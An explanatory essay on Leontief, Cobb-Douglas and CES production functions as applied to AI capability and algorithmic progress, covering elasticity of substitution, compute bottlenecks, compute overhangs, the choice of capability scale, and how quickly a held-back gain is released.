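# Complementary and substitutable inputs in production functions for AI capability

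## What is a production function, and how do the Leontief, Cobb-Douglas and CES forms differ?

A production function is a formula that gives the output obtainable from given quantities of inputs. A car maker's function might relate hours of work and number of machines to cars produced per month, while a country's relates labor and capital to national income. Humphrey (1997), in *Algebraic Production Functions and Their Uses Before Cobb-Douglas*, traces the idea to A. R. J. Turgot in 1767. In recent years, people who forecast artificial intelligence have also used production functions, because progress in AI depends on several inputs that grow at very different rates.

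Production functions for AI capability mainly use four inputs. Compute is the processing that chips perform, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Data is the text, images and other examples from which a model learns. Algorithms are the methods of building and training a model, and better ones get more capability from the same chips. Researcher labor is the work of finding better algorithms, once done only by people and now done partly by AI systems.

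Loosely speaking, two inputs are complements when a shortage of one limits what the other can do, and substitutes when plenty of one makes up for a lack of the other. The effect of adding more of one input depends heavily on which description fits. If research labor became a hundred times more plentiful while the supply of chips stayed fixed, progress would speed up thirtyfold under one production function, fourfold under another, and not at all under a third. The functions also differ on whether the idle labor builds up an overhang, meaning an extra gain once more chips arrive.

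### Two outputs: capability and the speed of progress

"AI progress" can refer to two different outputs, the capability of a trained model, meaning what it can do, and the speed at which algorithms improve. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give each its own production function in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In the capability function, algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data produce capability, while in the progress function, labor, AI systems and compute for experiments produce improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

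A simple capability function appears in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Writing Y for capability, T for training compute and A for algorithm quality, it is

Y = G(A × T)

where G is some increasing function. The product A × T is effective compute, physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new training method lets a model reach last year's level with half the compute, A has doubled, and a training run of a given size now counts for twice as much. Other capability functions open up the training run and look at its parts. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) starts from a scaling law, an empirical formula that predicts a model's error from the amount of data, the number of training steps and the size of the model, and turns that into a production function with those three inputs.

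The progress function needs more explaining. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write it as

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

The left side, dA/dt, is the rate at which algorithm quality rises. K is research compute, the chips that run experiments, and L is research labor. F is an ordinary production function that combines K and L into a single quantity of research effort. The three forms compared below are possible choices of F.

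The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort raises the speed of progress by only 41 percent, because many of the extra experiments repeat one another. The exponent φ (phi) captures how past discoveries affect the next one. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, θ A^(φ−1) F^λ. When φ is 1, steady effort yields steady percentage growth. When φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find. At φ = 0, for example, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. When φ is above 1, the growth rate would rise even with a constant research staff. The constant θ (theta) sets the overall productivity of research and makes the units consistent. Some papers write the exponent on A as 1−β, so their β is 1−φ, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.

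The two functions connect through A. Hiring a hundred more researchers raises dA/dt, so A grows faster. Existing models don't change, but the higher A enters the capability function at the next training run and results in better models.

"Compute" refers to different inputs in different production functions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes training compute, used to create a model; experimental compute, used to test research ideas; and inference compute, used to run finished models, including any that work as automated researchers. The same chips can often serve all three purposes, but a shortage of each has a different effect. Too little training compute limits capability directly, whereas too little experimental compute slows the growth of A.

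A progress function measures labor, L, with a single number. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of freshman computer science students could out-research Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. That seems wrong, and the objection also applies to large numbers of weak AI researchers. The usual defense is to count L in quality-adjusted units. This works as accounting, but the adjustment still has to specify how much weak researchers' work equals a strong researcher's.

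### The units of capability

Algorithm quality has a fairly natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one simple version of this measure, based on the training time needed to match the predictive accuracy of the 2019 model GPT-2, algorithm quality rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

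Capability has no such unit. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker measure it by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Another common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from scores on many benchmarks. Time horizon has grown exponentially over time, while the index has grown roughly linearly. The essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that these trends are essentially the same curve with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither axis measures capability itself. It points out that if time horizon were proportional to capability, the improvement from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its successor, Opus 4.6, would be bigger than all the progress before it.

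In a statement like "twice the data gives so much more capability", the size of the gain depends on the scale used to measure capability. Some properties of a production function don't depend on that scale, including how easily one input can replace another.

### The three formulas

We measure two inputs, x and z, as multiples of their starting quantities, so that x = z = 1 at the base point. Later, x will be the scarce input and z the abundant one. In a model of AI research, x might be chips and z researchers.

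The Leontief form takes its name from the economist Wassily Leontief, whose 1941 book on the structure of the American economy described industries that use their inputs in fixed proportions:

Y = min(x, z)

A car needs four tires and one steering wheel, so a factory with 400 tires and 150 steering wheels can finish 100 cars, and the 50 spare steering wheels add nothing to output. In the Leontief form, the binding input, the one whose scarcity currently limits output, alone determines how much is produced. Any amount of the other input beyond what can be used with it is slack.

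The Cobb-Douglas form multiplies the inputs together, each raised to a power:

Y = x^a z^(1−a)

with a between 0 and 1. Its origin is unusually well documented, because Paul Douglas told the story himself. According to Douglas (1967), in *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, he was lecturing at Amherst College in the spring of 1927 and had plotted employment, capital and output in American manufacturing from 1899 to 1922 on logarithmic paper. The output curve lay between the other two, a quarter to a third of the way from the labor curve to the capital curve. He asked Charles Cobb, a mathematician at the college, for a formula that would measure the effect of each factor. Cobb suggested the product of powers, and a least-squares fit gave an exponent of about 0.75 for labor and therefore 0.25 for capital. One can see the exponents in the chart, since on logarithmic paper the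 formula is a weighted average and puts output a quarter of the way from labor to capital.

Cobb and Douglas published the work in 1928, after what Douglas remembered as a very hostile reception. A lasting criticism, made later, was that they had assumed without testing that the exponents add up to 1, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. When Douglas later let the exponents vary freely, their sum still came out very close to 1. Humphrey credits J. H. von Thünen and Knut Wicksell with finding the formula long before Cobb and Douglas. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies it to AI research, with compute in place of capital, the number of people employed in AI-related occupations in place of labor, and new knowledge as the output.

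The third form is the constant elasticity of substitution function, or CES:

Y = [a x^ρ + (1−a) z^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is again a weight between 0 and 1, and ρ (rho), the substitution parameter, can take any value up to 1. *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020) credits a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow with introducing the function to economics, but also treats the formula as something several people discovered at about the same time. *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions* (Embrey, 2019) lists a version from 1954.

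### Output elasticity and the elasticity of substitution

Two different elasticities describe these functions, and mixing them up causes a good deal of trouble.

The output elasticity of an input is the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by one percent and the others stay the same. In Cobb-Douglas it is that input's exponent, so Douglas's figures meant that one percent more labor gave three quarters of a percent more output.

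The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), describes a pair. It is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that offsets a one percent change in their relative marginal value, at constant output. An input's marginal value is the extra output from one more unit of it. John Hicks introduced the concept in 1932 and Joan Robinson, independently, in 1933, as HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* recounts. In symbols, with MPx and MPz for the two marginal values,

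σ = d ln(z/x) / d ln(MPx/MPz)

For the CES function, the ratio of marginal values is [a/(1−a)] × (z/x)^(1−ρ). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an elasticity of substitution of σ = 1/(1−ρ). The function is called CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution", because σ is the same at every combination of inputs. A ρ of −0.4 gives a σ of 0.71, and a ρ of 0.5 gives a σ of 2.

A cost-minimizing firm chooses its inputs so that the ratio of their marginal products equals the ratio of their prices. Suppose x becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to z. With σ = 0.71, the firm cuts its use of x relative to z by only about 7 percent, so x's share of spending rises. With σ = 2, it cuts back by nearly 20 percent, and x's share falls. Economists call inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 (ρ negative) and gross substitutes when σ is above 1 (ρ positive).

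"Complementary" also has a weaker meaning, which often causes confusion: two inputs are complementary whenever more of one raises the marginal value of the other. Every CES function with ρ below 1 has this property, even when its inputs are gross substitutes. So when *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* concludes that data, training steps and model size are "pairwise complementary", we can't tell from that phrase alone whether σ is above or below 1.

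The elasticity of substitution, σ, stays the same when the output scale changes, because it depends only on which combinations of inputs give equal output. Measuring AI capability by time horizon or by an index of benchmark scores therefore gives the same σ, as long as both measures rank models in the same order, but the output elasticities will generally differ.

### Leontief and Cobb-Douglas as special cases of CES

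CES contains the other two forms. Its simplest case is ρ = 1, where the powers disappear and output is the weighted sum Y = ax + (1−a)z, so the inputs are perfect substitutes. Whitfill and Wu use such a sum when they imagine an AI that can do everything a human researcher does. Total research labor is then the number of humans plus the number of AI copies that the available inference compute can run.

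As ρ approaches 0, the CES formula approaches Cobb-Douglas. Setting ρ to 0 directly would put 1/0 in the exponent, so we take the limit of the logarithm of output, ln[a x^ρ + (1−a) z^ρ] / ρ. The numerator and denominator both go to zero, so we can use L'Hôpital's rule and replace each with its derivative with respect to ρ. The limit is a ln x + (1−a) ln z, which is the logarithm of x^a z^(1−a).

As ρ approaches minus infinity, the CES function approaches the Leontief function. If x = 1 and z = 2, a large negative ρ makes z^ρ tiny compared with x^ρ, so output is close to a^(1/ρ) × x. Because 1/ρ is nearly zero, a^(1/ρ) is nearly 1, and output is close to x, the smaller input.

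A single model can use different substitution parameters at different levels. Tadepalli breaks AI research into a continuum of tasks. Within any task that AI can do, human and AI work add up, as with ρ = 1. Across tasks, outputs combine through a CES function with σ below 1, so a task nobody can speed up limits total research output. Whether AI and human researchers are substitutes therefore depends on whether one asks about a single task or the whole research program.

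### What the weight a means

In Cobb-Douglas the exponent a is the output elasticity of x everywhere. People often read the CES weight in the same way, and in general that is a mistake. The output elasticity of x in a CES function is

a x^ρ / [a x^ρ + (1−a) z^ρ]

which equals a when x = z, and so at the base point, but drifts away from it when one input outgrows the other. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, each input has an output elasticity of 0.5 at the start. After z has grown a hundredfold with x unchanged, the elasticity of z has fallen to 0.14 and that of x has risen to 0.86. One more percent of the plentiful input now adds about a seventh of a percent to output.

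The inputs to a CES function need a common base point because the function's weights otherwise depend on the units of measurement. Embrey gives the example of a goldsmith who uses 100 grams of gold for each month of skilled labor and spends equal amounts on both, so gold's true share of costs is one half. If we fit an ordinary CES function with ρ = −1 to this business, the weight on gold is 100/101 when gold is measured in grams and 1/10,001 when it is measured in tonnes. Dividing each input by its quantity at a chosen base point, which economists call normalization, makes the weight one half in any units. In AI research, one input is measured in operations and the other in people, so a weight from a function without a stated base point cannot be used to judge how much either input matters.

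### Small changes and large ones

The table starts from the base point with a = 0.5 and output equal to 1, then increases z while x stays at 1.

| Form | ρ | σ | z doubles | z grows tenfold | z grows a hundredfold | z grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief | −∞ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CES, gross complements | −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
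| CES, gross substitutes | 0.5 | 2 | 1.46 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |
| Perfect substitutes | 1 | ∞ | 1.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 | no limit |

Leontief output differs from the rest starting in the first column of results, because the two inputs are exactly in balance at the base point and extra z adds no output. The other forms barely differ when z doubles, with gross complements (ρ = −0.4) producing only 2.4 percent less than Cobb-Douglas. When z increases a hundredfold, Cobb-Douglas produces about two and a half times as much as gross complements, and gross substitutes produce nearly eight times as much as gross complements.

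There is a short explanation for this pattern. Near the base point the logarithm of output is approximately

(1−a) u + ½ ρ a(1−a) u²

where u is the logarithm of z. The first term does not contain ρ at all, so every CES function with the same weight starts out with the same slope. Substitutability enters only through the second term, which grows with the square of the logarithmic change. For a doubling, u is 0.69 and u² is about 0.5; for a hundredfold increase u² is about 21.

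This makes ρ hard to estimate. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on automated AI research, points out that economists often estimate ρ in settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold. Over that range, they have to distinguish output multiples of 1.38 and 1.41, a difference that ordinary errors in measuring output or capital can easily hide. Forecasts about AI then apply the estimate to increases of a thousandfold or more, where the result depends almost entirely on ρ. The note adds that economists favor the CES formula largely for its convenient theoretical properties, and that nobody has tested it over such large ranges. The formula assumes a constant σ, which could hold well for a doubling and fail for a millionfold change.

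### The ceiling that a fixed input sets

The last column of the table contains a finite number for gross complements, and it follows directly from the formula. Hold x at 1, so that output is [a + (1−a) z^ρ]^(1/ρ). If ρ is negative, z^ρ shrinks toward zero as z grows, and the second term drops out. Output therefore approaches

a^(1/ρ)

and never passes it, however large z becomes. With a = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4 this is 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7. If x is some other fixed quantity, the ceiling is a^(1/ρ) times x, so doubling the scarce input doubles the ceiling. When ρ is zero or positive, z^ρ does not shrink and there is no ceiling.

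Removing x altogether also distinguishes the cases. When ρ is negative or zero, output falls to zero because both inputs are essential. When ρ = 0.5 and the inputs have equal weights, each unit of z still produces a quarter of a unit of output without any x.

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ near zero. With the weight a on the fixed input held at 0.5, the ceiling is 2 for ρ = −1, 4 for ρ = −0.5, 32 for ρ = −0.2 and 1,024 for ρ = −0.1. Forethought uses these ceilings to examine how far extra researchers could speed up AI research on a fixed stock of chips. It sets the weight at 0.5 throughout and treats it as less important than ρ, which is hard to accept for the height of the ceiling. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 20 with a weight of 0.3, 5.7 with 0.5 and 2.4 with 0.7. At ρ = −0.2, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give ceilings of 412 and 6. Since the weight equals the output elasticity of the fixed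 input at the base point, estimating the ceiling requires estimating how much that input matters today as well as ρ.

In the progress function, the ceiling applies to research effort F, and the speed of progress depends on F^λ. If parallel work overlaps enough that λ is 0.5, a ceiling of 5.7 on effort becomes a ceiling of 2.4 on speed.

When the ceiling on output is higher, it can also take a much larger increase in z to get close to it. With ρ = −0.4, a hundredfold increase in z brings output to 69 percent of its maximum. With ρ = −0.2, the same increase brings output to about 6, less than a fifth of its maximum of 32, and even a millionfold increase brings it to only about three quarters of that maximum.

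## Under which forms does an unused input build up a gain that is released later?

Writers on AI often use the word "overhang" for the case where the unused input is computing power. *Computing Overhang*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines the term as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Chips accumulate while methods lag behind, and a better method can then run on all of them at once. The page cites a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which found that computers solved a benchmark problem in production planning 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

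These figures show that algorithms mattered a great deal, but not that the growth in hardware made them more valuable. If the algorithms of 2003 would also have been 43,000 times faster on a 1988 computer, the two improvements simply multiplied. An overhang builds up only if an abundance of one input raises the gain from relieving a shortage of the other.

Nathan Barnard argued in a December 2022 LessWrong post that an unused input builds up a gain that is released later when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1. He was interested in policy, and saw reasons to prefer that very powerful AI come from more compute rather than better algorithms, partly because fewer actors could then build it and progress would be less likely to speed up without warning. Increasing one input is a riskier policy if it also builds up a gain that the other input can release.

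His condition is correct, but a formula he uses to derive it is wrong. For two inputs a and b that work only in fixed proportions, he starts from y = min(a, b) and writes that doubling the productivity of a gives min(a/2, b). The new function should be min(2a, b), since each unit of a now does the work of two. If a clothing workshop has five workers and five sewing machines, and the workers learn to run two machines each, output stays at min(10, 5) = 5. The training creates slack in labor, which the workshop can use only by adding machines. Five more machines would now double output, whereas before the training they would have added nothing.

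### The condition and its proof

Let x be the scarce input and z the abundant one, as before, and suppose that relief multiplies x by some factor k. The gain from relief is the ratio of output afterwards to output before:

Y(kx, z) / Y(x, z)

An overhang exists if a larger z makes this ratio larger.

It is easiest to begin with a very small relief. One percent more x raises CES output by s percent, where s is the output elasticity from the previous section:

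s = a x^ρ / [a x^ρ + (1−a) z^ρ]

To find how s responds to more z, write P for a x^ρ and Q for (1−a) z^ρ, so that s = P/(P+Q). Raising z leaves P alone and changes Q at the rate ρQ for each unit of ln z. The quotient rule then gives

ds / d ln z = −ρPQ / (P+Q)² = −ρ s (1−s)

Both s and 1−s lie between 0 and 1, so the sign depends only on ρ. If ρ is negative (σ below 1), more z raises the percentage gain from relieving x. If ρ is zero (the Cobb-Douglas form), more z leaves that gain unchanged. If ρ is positive, more z lowers it.

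The result holds for an increase in x of any size. A tenfold increase is a series of tiny percentage increases, and the logarithm of the total gain is the sum of s times the step size over all of them. When ρ is negative, extra z raises s at every step and therefore raises the total gain.

The ratio s/(1−s), where s is the elasticity of output with respect to the scarce input x, shows how quickly an overhang builds. It equals [a/(1−a)] × (z/x)^(−ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, each tenfold increase in z relative to x multiplies the ratio by about 2.5, so s rises from 0.5 when x and z are equal to 0.72 when z is ten times x. The elasticity can approach 1 but not exceed it, so a tenfold increase in x never raises output more than tenfold. In the Leontief form, s jumps to 1 as soon as x falls short.

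An input is literally unused only in the Leontief form, where surplus machines or workers stand idle. In the other forms, every unit of z adds something. With gross complements, each additional unit adds less as long as x stays scarce, and the overhang is this lost contribution.

The same process can show up in a firm's budget. When a firm buys its inputs at market prices and minimizes its costs, s is also the share of spending that goes to x. *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity* (Stern, 2008) recounts that Hicks devised the elasticity of substitution to study how the income shares of labor and capital change when their ratio changes. If a surplus of one input is building up an overhang, the scarce input's share of the budget should therefore grow, even while the firm uses more of the abundant one.

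### A tenfold relief, with and without a surplus

The table gives output before and after x rises from 1 to 10, with equal weights. In the first pair of columns, z is 1, so there is no surplus of z when x rises. In the second pair, z has already grown to 100.

| Form | Output, z = 1 | Gain from relief | Output, z = 100 | Gain from relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief | 1 → 1 | 1 | 1 → 10 | 10 |
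| Gross complements (ρ = −0.4) | 1 → 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 → 24.5 | 6.2 |
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | 1 → 3.2 | 3.2 | 10 → 31.6 | 3.2 |
| Gross substitutes (ρ = 0.5) | 1 → 4.3 | 4.3 | 30.3 → 43.3 | 1.4 |
| Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | 1 → 5.5 | 5.5 | 50.5 → 55 | 1.1 |

If x rises to 10 before z increases, raising z from 1 to 100 multiplies output by exactly ten in every row. The factor is the same across rows because the chosen weights are equal and 10 is the geometric midpoint of 1 and 100. The rows differ in how much of this gain arrives while x is still scarce.

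Under a Leontief production function, output stays at 1 however much z accumulates, and the entire tenfold gain comes when the bottleneck is relieved.

With ρ = −0.4, the increase in z raises output 3.9-fold immediately, and a further factor of about 2.6 comes only when the shortage of x is relieved. Relieving it then raises output 6.2-fold. The extra x would have raised output 2.4-fold without a surplus of z, and the remaining factor of 2.6 is the gain that the shortage had held back, which is the only part that counts as overhang.

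Under Cobb-Douglas, the surplus of z has already raised output from 1 to 10 before the shortage of x ends, so no gain remains to be released. Output still rises 3.2-fold when x arrives, but it would have risen by the same proportion if no z had accumulated. An observer who sees a large improvement after a shortage ends therefore can't infer that an overhang caused it.

With gross substitutes, the opposite of an overhang occurs. The gain from increasing x shrinks as z grows, because z replaces much of what x would have contributed. When z reaches 100, output is 30, and a tenfold increase in x raises it by only 43 percent. The same increase at the start would have raised output more than fourfold. With perfect substitutes the effect is stronger, and the increase in x hardly raises output.

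The size of an overhang depends on the magnitude of ρ as well as its sign. With ρ = −0.2, the same surplus raises the gain from relieving the bottleneck from 2.8 to 4.6, a factor of about 1.7, compared with 2.6 at ρ = −0.4. Small surpluses add very little. Even with ρ = −0.4, doubling z beforehand raises the gain from doubling x only from 1.38 to 1.45.

The proof also links the compute bottleneck to the overhang, which people often discuss separately. Whitfill and Wu identify gross complements as the case in which a shortage of research compute would hold back AI systems that supply ever more research labor. Forethought calls the same case, ρ below zero, a hard bottleneck. In the table, the bottleneck is the difference between the 3.9-fold gain from extra z while x is scarce and the tenfold gain when x is ample. The overhang is the same difference, realized later when x increases. Anyone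 who expects compute to bottleneck automated research because σ is below 1 should also expect additional chips to be worth more after the labor has accumulated. Whether the gain would come as a sudden step or a faster climb depends in part on how quickly the chips arrive.

### Two meanings of "complement"

Barnard's reason for his condition is weaker than the condition itself. He writes that overhangs make sense for complements because having more of one input raises the returns to increasing the others. This is the weaker sense of complementarity, which economists associate with Francis Edgeworth and Vilfredo Pareto. It requires the cross-partial derivative ∂²Y/∂x∂z, the effect of one input on the marginal product of the other, to be positive.

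If an overhang meant only that relief adds more units of output when z is larger, every CES function with ρ below 1 would have one. In the table, relief under Cobb-Douglas adds 2.2 units when z = 1 and 21.6 units when z = 100. With gross substitutes it adds 3.3 units and then 13.1, and with perfect substitutes it adds 4.5 units in both cases. Nearly every production function would have an overhang by this definition, and the Cobb-Douglas overhang would be slightly larger than the one with ρ = −0.4, where relief adds 20.6 units.

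People who fear an overhang can't have this in mind. Under Cobb-Douglas with an exponent of 1/2 on z, a hundredfold surplus of z multiplies output by ten both before and after the scarce input increases. The increase therefore adds ten times as many units of output, but only because output was already ten times higher, which anyone watching it would have seen.

Stern traces much of the confusion to repeated changes in terminology. Hicks renamed Edgeworth's complements "q-complements" in 1970, and Stern distinguishes four basic concepts of substitutability and ten elasticities based on them. He notes that with two inputs and constant returns to scale, the inputs are always q-complements, so that label can't separate the cases that matter for an overhang, whereas "gross complements" (σ below 1) can.

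The two meanings give opposite answers in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), which models an economy that produces with physical capital, labor and AI capital. Labor and AI capital have a σ of 2, so they are gross substitutes. But more AI capital raises the marginal product of labor, and with it the wage, so they are complements in Edgeworth's sense. Yango finds that more AI capital lowers the wage only when σ exceeds about 3. The model still has no overhang between labor and AI capital, because an extra worker raises output by a smaller percentage as AI capital accumulates.

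Suppose output is the CES quantity F raised to a power ν (nu), for example because physical capital takes a fixed share of income or because duplicated work makes research effort less than proportionally productive. The cross-partial derivative then has the same sign as ν − ρ, so the inputs are complements in Edgeworth's sense when ρ is below ν. With ν = 1, this is again the condition that ρ is below 1. In Yango's model, ν is 0.67 and ρ is 0.5, so labor and AI capital are also complements in this sense. If ν and ρ are both 0.5, the two inputs' contributions add up, and neither input affects the other's marginal product.

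As ν shrinks toward zero, the power function behaves more like a logarithm and Edgeworth's test becomes ρ < 0. Applied to the logarithm of output, Edgeworth's test is therefore the test for gross complements. The condition for an overhang in percentage terms does not depend on ν. Raising output to the power ν multiplies the logarithm of every gain by ν, so duplicated research shrinks an overhang but does not eliminate it. With ν = 0.5, the 2.4-fold and 6.2-fold gains become 1.6-fold and 2.5-fold.

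### When output has no natural unit

The conditions ρ < 1 and ρ < 0 differ only because the second applies to the logarithm of output. This is awkward for AI because capability has no agreed unit, and taking a logarithm is just one way to rescale it. *Ordinal Complementarity* (Almuzara, García-Vázquez and Mullins, 2026) shows that in a CES function with ρ between 0 and 1, the inputs are complements when measured by output and substitutes when measured by its logarithm.

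Economists met this problem long ago in the theory of demand. A utility function attaches numbers to a consumer's preferences, but only the ranking means anything, and any increasing function of the numbers would serve equally well. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part II*, rejected Edgeworth's definition for that reason. Translated to capability, suppose that a benchmark reports M = G(Y), where G is increasing. Then

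∂²M/∂x∂z = G′(Y) ∂²Y/∂x∂z + G″(Y) (∂Y/∂x)(∂Y/∂z)

The second term can have either sign, since G″ is positive where the scale stretches differences and negative where it squeezes them. It can also outweigh the first term, so the same pair of inputs can count as complements on one scale and competitors on another.

Suppose a test's score is Y/(1+Y), which approaches 100 percent as Y grows. With ρ = −0.4 and no surplus, tenfold relief raises the score from 50 to 71 percent, a gain of 21 points. After z has grown to 100, the same relief raises it from 80 to 96 percent, a gain of 16 points. The production function hasn't changed, but the overhang no longer shows in the test results because most of the improvement happened in a range where different systems get nearly the same score.

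In an education example from Almuzara and colleagues' paper, a child's later skill is the sum of current skill, investment and chance, with no interaction between them. Extra investment still raises high-school completion most among low-skill children, because the others would finish anyway, and it raises college completion most among high-skill children, because the others are far from the threshold. Similarly, an easy AI benchmark could make abundant inputs look like substitutes for the scarce input, and a very hard benchmark could make them look like complements.

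The size of a jump in progress also depends on the measure in real data. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024 on Epoch's own index of benchmark scores, and by 40 percent in October 2024 on METR's time horizon. Some of the difference may reflect the different tasks in the two measures.

Under the Leontief form, a surplus of z makes the jump in output larger on any increasing scale. The surplus has no effect before the relief, so output starts from the same level with or without it, but ends higher with it. With ordinary gross complements, the surplus also raises the starting level, from 1 to 3.9 in the table. The jumps with and without the surplus then cover different parts of the scale, so their ranking can depend on which scale is used. The choice of scale matters less the closer the surplus is to having no effect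 before the relief.

The other forms can be compared by how much extra z would raise capability as much as the tenfold relief of x. If z starts at 1, it must increase tenfold in every row of the table except Leontief. If z starts at 100, Cobb-Douglas still requires a tenfold increase, while gross substitutes require 48 percent more z and perfect substitutes 9 percent more. With ρ = −0.4, no amount of extra z is enough once z is at least about 3.6 times as plentiful as x. These amounts depend only on which combinations of inputs give equal capability, so they are the same on every scale that ranks systems in the same order.

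For the same reason, a change of scale does not alter the elasticity of substitution. It also preserves a ceiling, provided the ceiling is defined by what the inputs can achieve. With ρ = −0.4 and x fixed at 1, no quantity of z can match a system that has 5.7 units of each input. On the test with scores of Y/(1+Y), that limit is about 85 percent. The test's maximum of 100 percent is not this kind of ceiling, because scores also approach it under Cobb-Douglas, where enough z can reach any level of capability.

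All of this assumes that the competing scales agree on which of two systems is more capable, but current proposals for measuring AI don't always do so. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI companies should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, accepts that perplexity is an excellent research tool but points out that it describes a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, which teaches the model to do things like write code and solve science problems.

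Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much this omission matters for models whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity before reinforcement learning, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose over time at 52 percent of the pace of the best such models, with a confidence interval from 35 to 75 percent. Two models can therefore have the same perplexity but substantially different index scores, so rescaling one measure cannot turn it into the other. Compute spent on reinforcement learning has an output elasticity of zero in a production function for perplexity but must have a positive one in a production function for the index. σ can also differ between the two functions, so a surplus could build up an overhang in one measure of capability and none in the other.

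## Does the release appear as a jump in capability or as faster progress?

Complementarity determines how large a held-back gain can become. How quickly the gain arrives depends on how quickly the scarce input grows once its shortage eases. If chips arrive over several years, the gain does too, but most of it can appear in the next model if a single discovery removes the shortage.

### Output cannot outrun its fastest-growing input

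All the production functions compared so far have constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output. The output elasticities of the two inputs, s and 1−s, then add up to 1, and output grows at a weighted average of the inputs' growth rates:

g_Y = s·g_x + (1−s)·g_z

Both weights lie between 0 and 1, so output never grows faster than the faster-growing input. The limit also holds for large changes. If x rises fourfold while z only doubles, output rises at most fourfold, because even raising both inputs fourfold would multiply output by exactly four.

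Complementarity changes how much each input's growth contributes to output growth, but output still cannot grow faster than its fastest-growing input. With equal weights on x and z, ρ = −0.4 and a hundredfold surplus of z, for example, s is 0.86, so a 1% increase in x raises output by about 0.86%. A sudden increase in x therefore passes through almost in full, but no value of ρ turns a slow increase into a sudden one.

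Suppose z stays at 100 while x starts at 1 and quadruples every year, so x catches up with z after about 3.3 years.

| Form | Output growth at the start | Output growth as x reaches z | Total gain in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leontief | 4× a year | 4× a year, then none | 100 |
| Gross complements (ρ = −0.4) | 3.3× a year | 2× a year | 26 |
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | 2× a year | 2× a year | 10 |
| Gross substitutes (ρ = 0.5) | 1.1× a year | 2× a year | 3.3 |

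With gross complements, output grows fastest at the start and slows as the surplus runs out. Postwar Germany and Japan followed a similar path. In *Transition Dynamics in Vintage Capital Models*, Gilchrist and Williams (2004) attribute the two countries' rapid growth to capital accumulation. New technology was built into new machines, so it could spread only as fast as firms invested. Their model reproduces a long period of high but gradually declining productivity growth.

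Increasing returns to scale loosen the limit on growth. Effective compute, A × T, quadruples when algorithm quality and training compute both double, so the two inputs' growth rates add. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. If algorithm quality rises 2.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 12.5-fold a year, which is faster than either input but still steady growth.

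### How long catching up takes

Under the Leontief form, the time it takes to use up a surplus is the logarithm of the gap between the inputs divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the gap closes each year. If the gap is hundredfold and the abundant input stays fixed, a scarce input that grows fourfold a year catches up in 3.3 years. At the fivefold growth of training compute, it would take 2.9 years, and at the 2.5-fold growth Epoch AI finds in the computing power of newly sold AI chips, it would take 5 years. Catching up takes longer if the abundant input also grows: if the scarce input x quadruples and the abundant input z doubles every year, the gap halves each year and closes in 6.6 years.

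The same arithmetic applies to a company that draws on a larger supply of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's AI compute roughly tripled that year. OpenAI could outgrow the world because most AI chips still served other users. In Epoch AI's example, the two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, start with 20 percent of the total and keep growing a third faster than the world. They double their share in about two and a half years and hold around 80 percent within five. After that, with the surplus used up, their growth has to slow to that of world supply.

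A discovery can close the same gap much faster. Suppose x is the quality of a training method, z is the stock of chips, and the two combine in the Leontief form with hundredfold slack in chips. A method a hundred times better releases the whole hundredfold gain in the next training run. This doesn't break the limit on growth, because x also rose a hundredfold. The gain still has to wait for that run to finish. Epoch AI finds that the duration of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and sees economic reasons to keep runs below about nine months.

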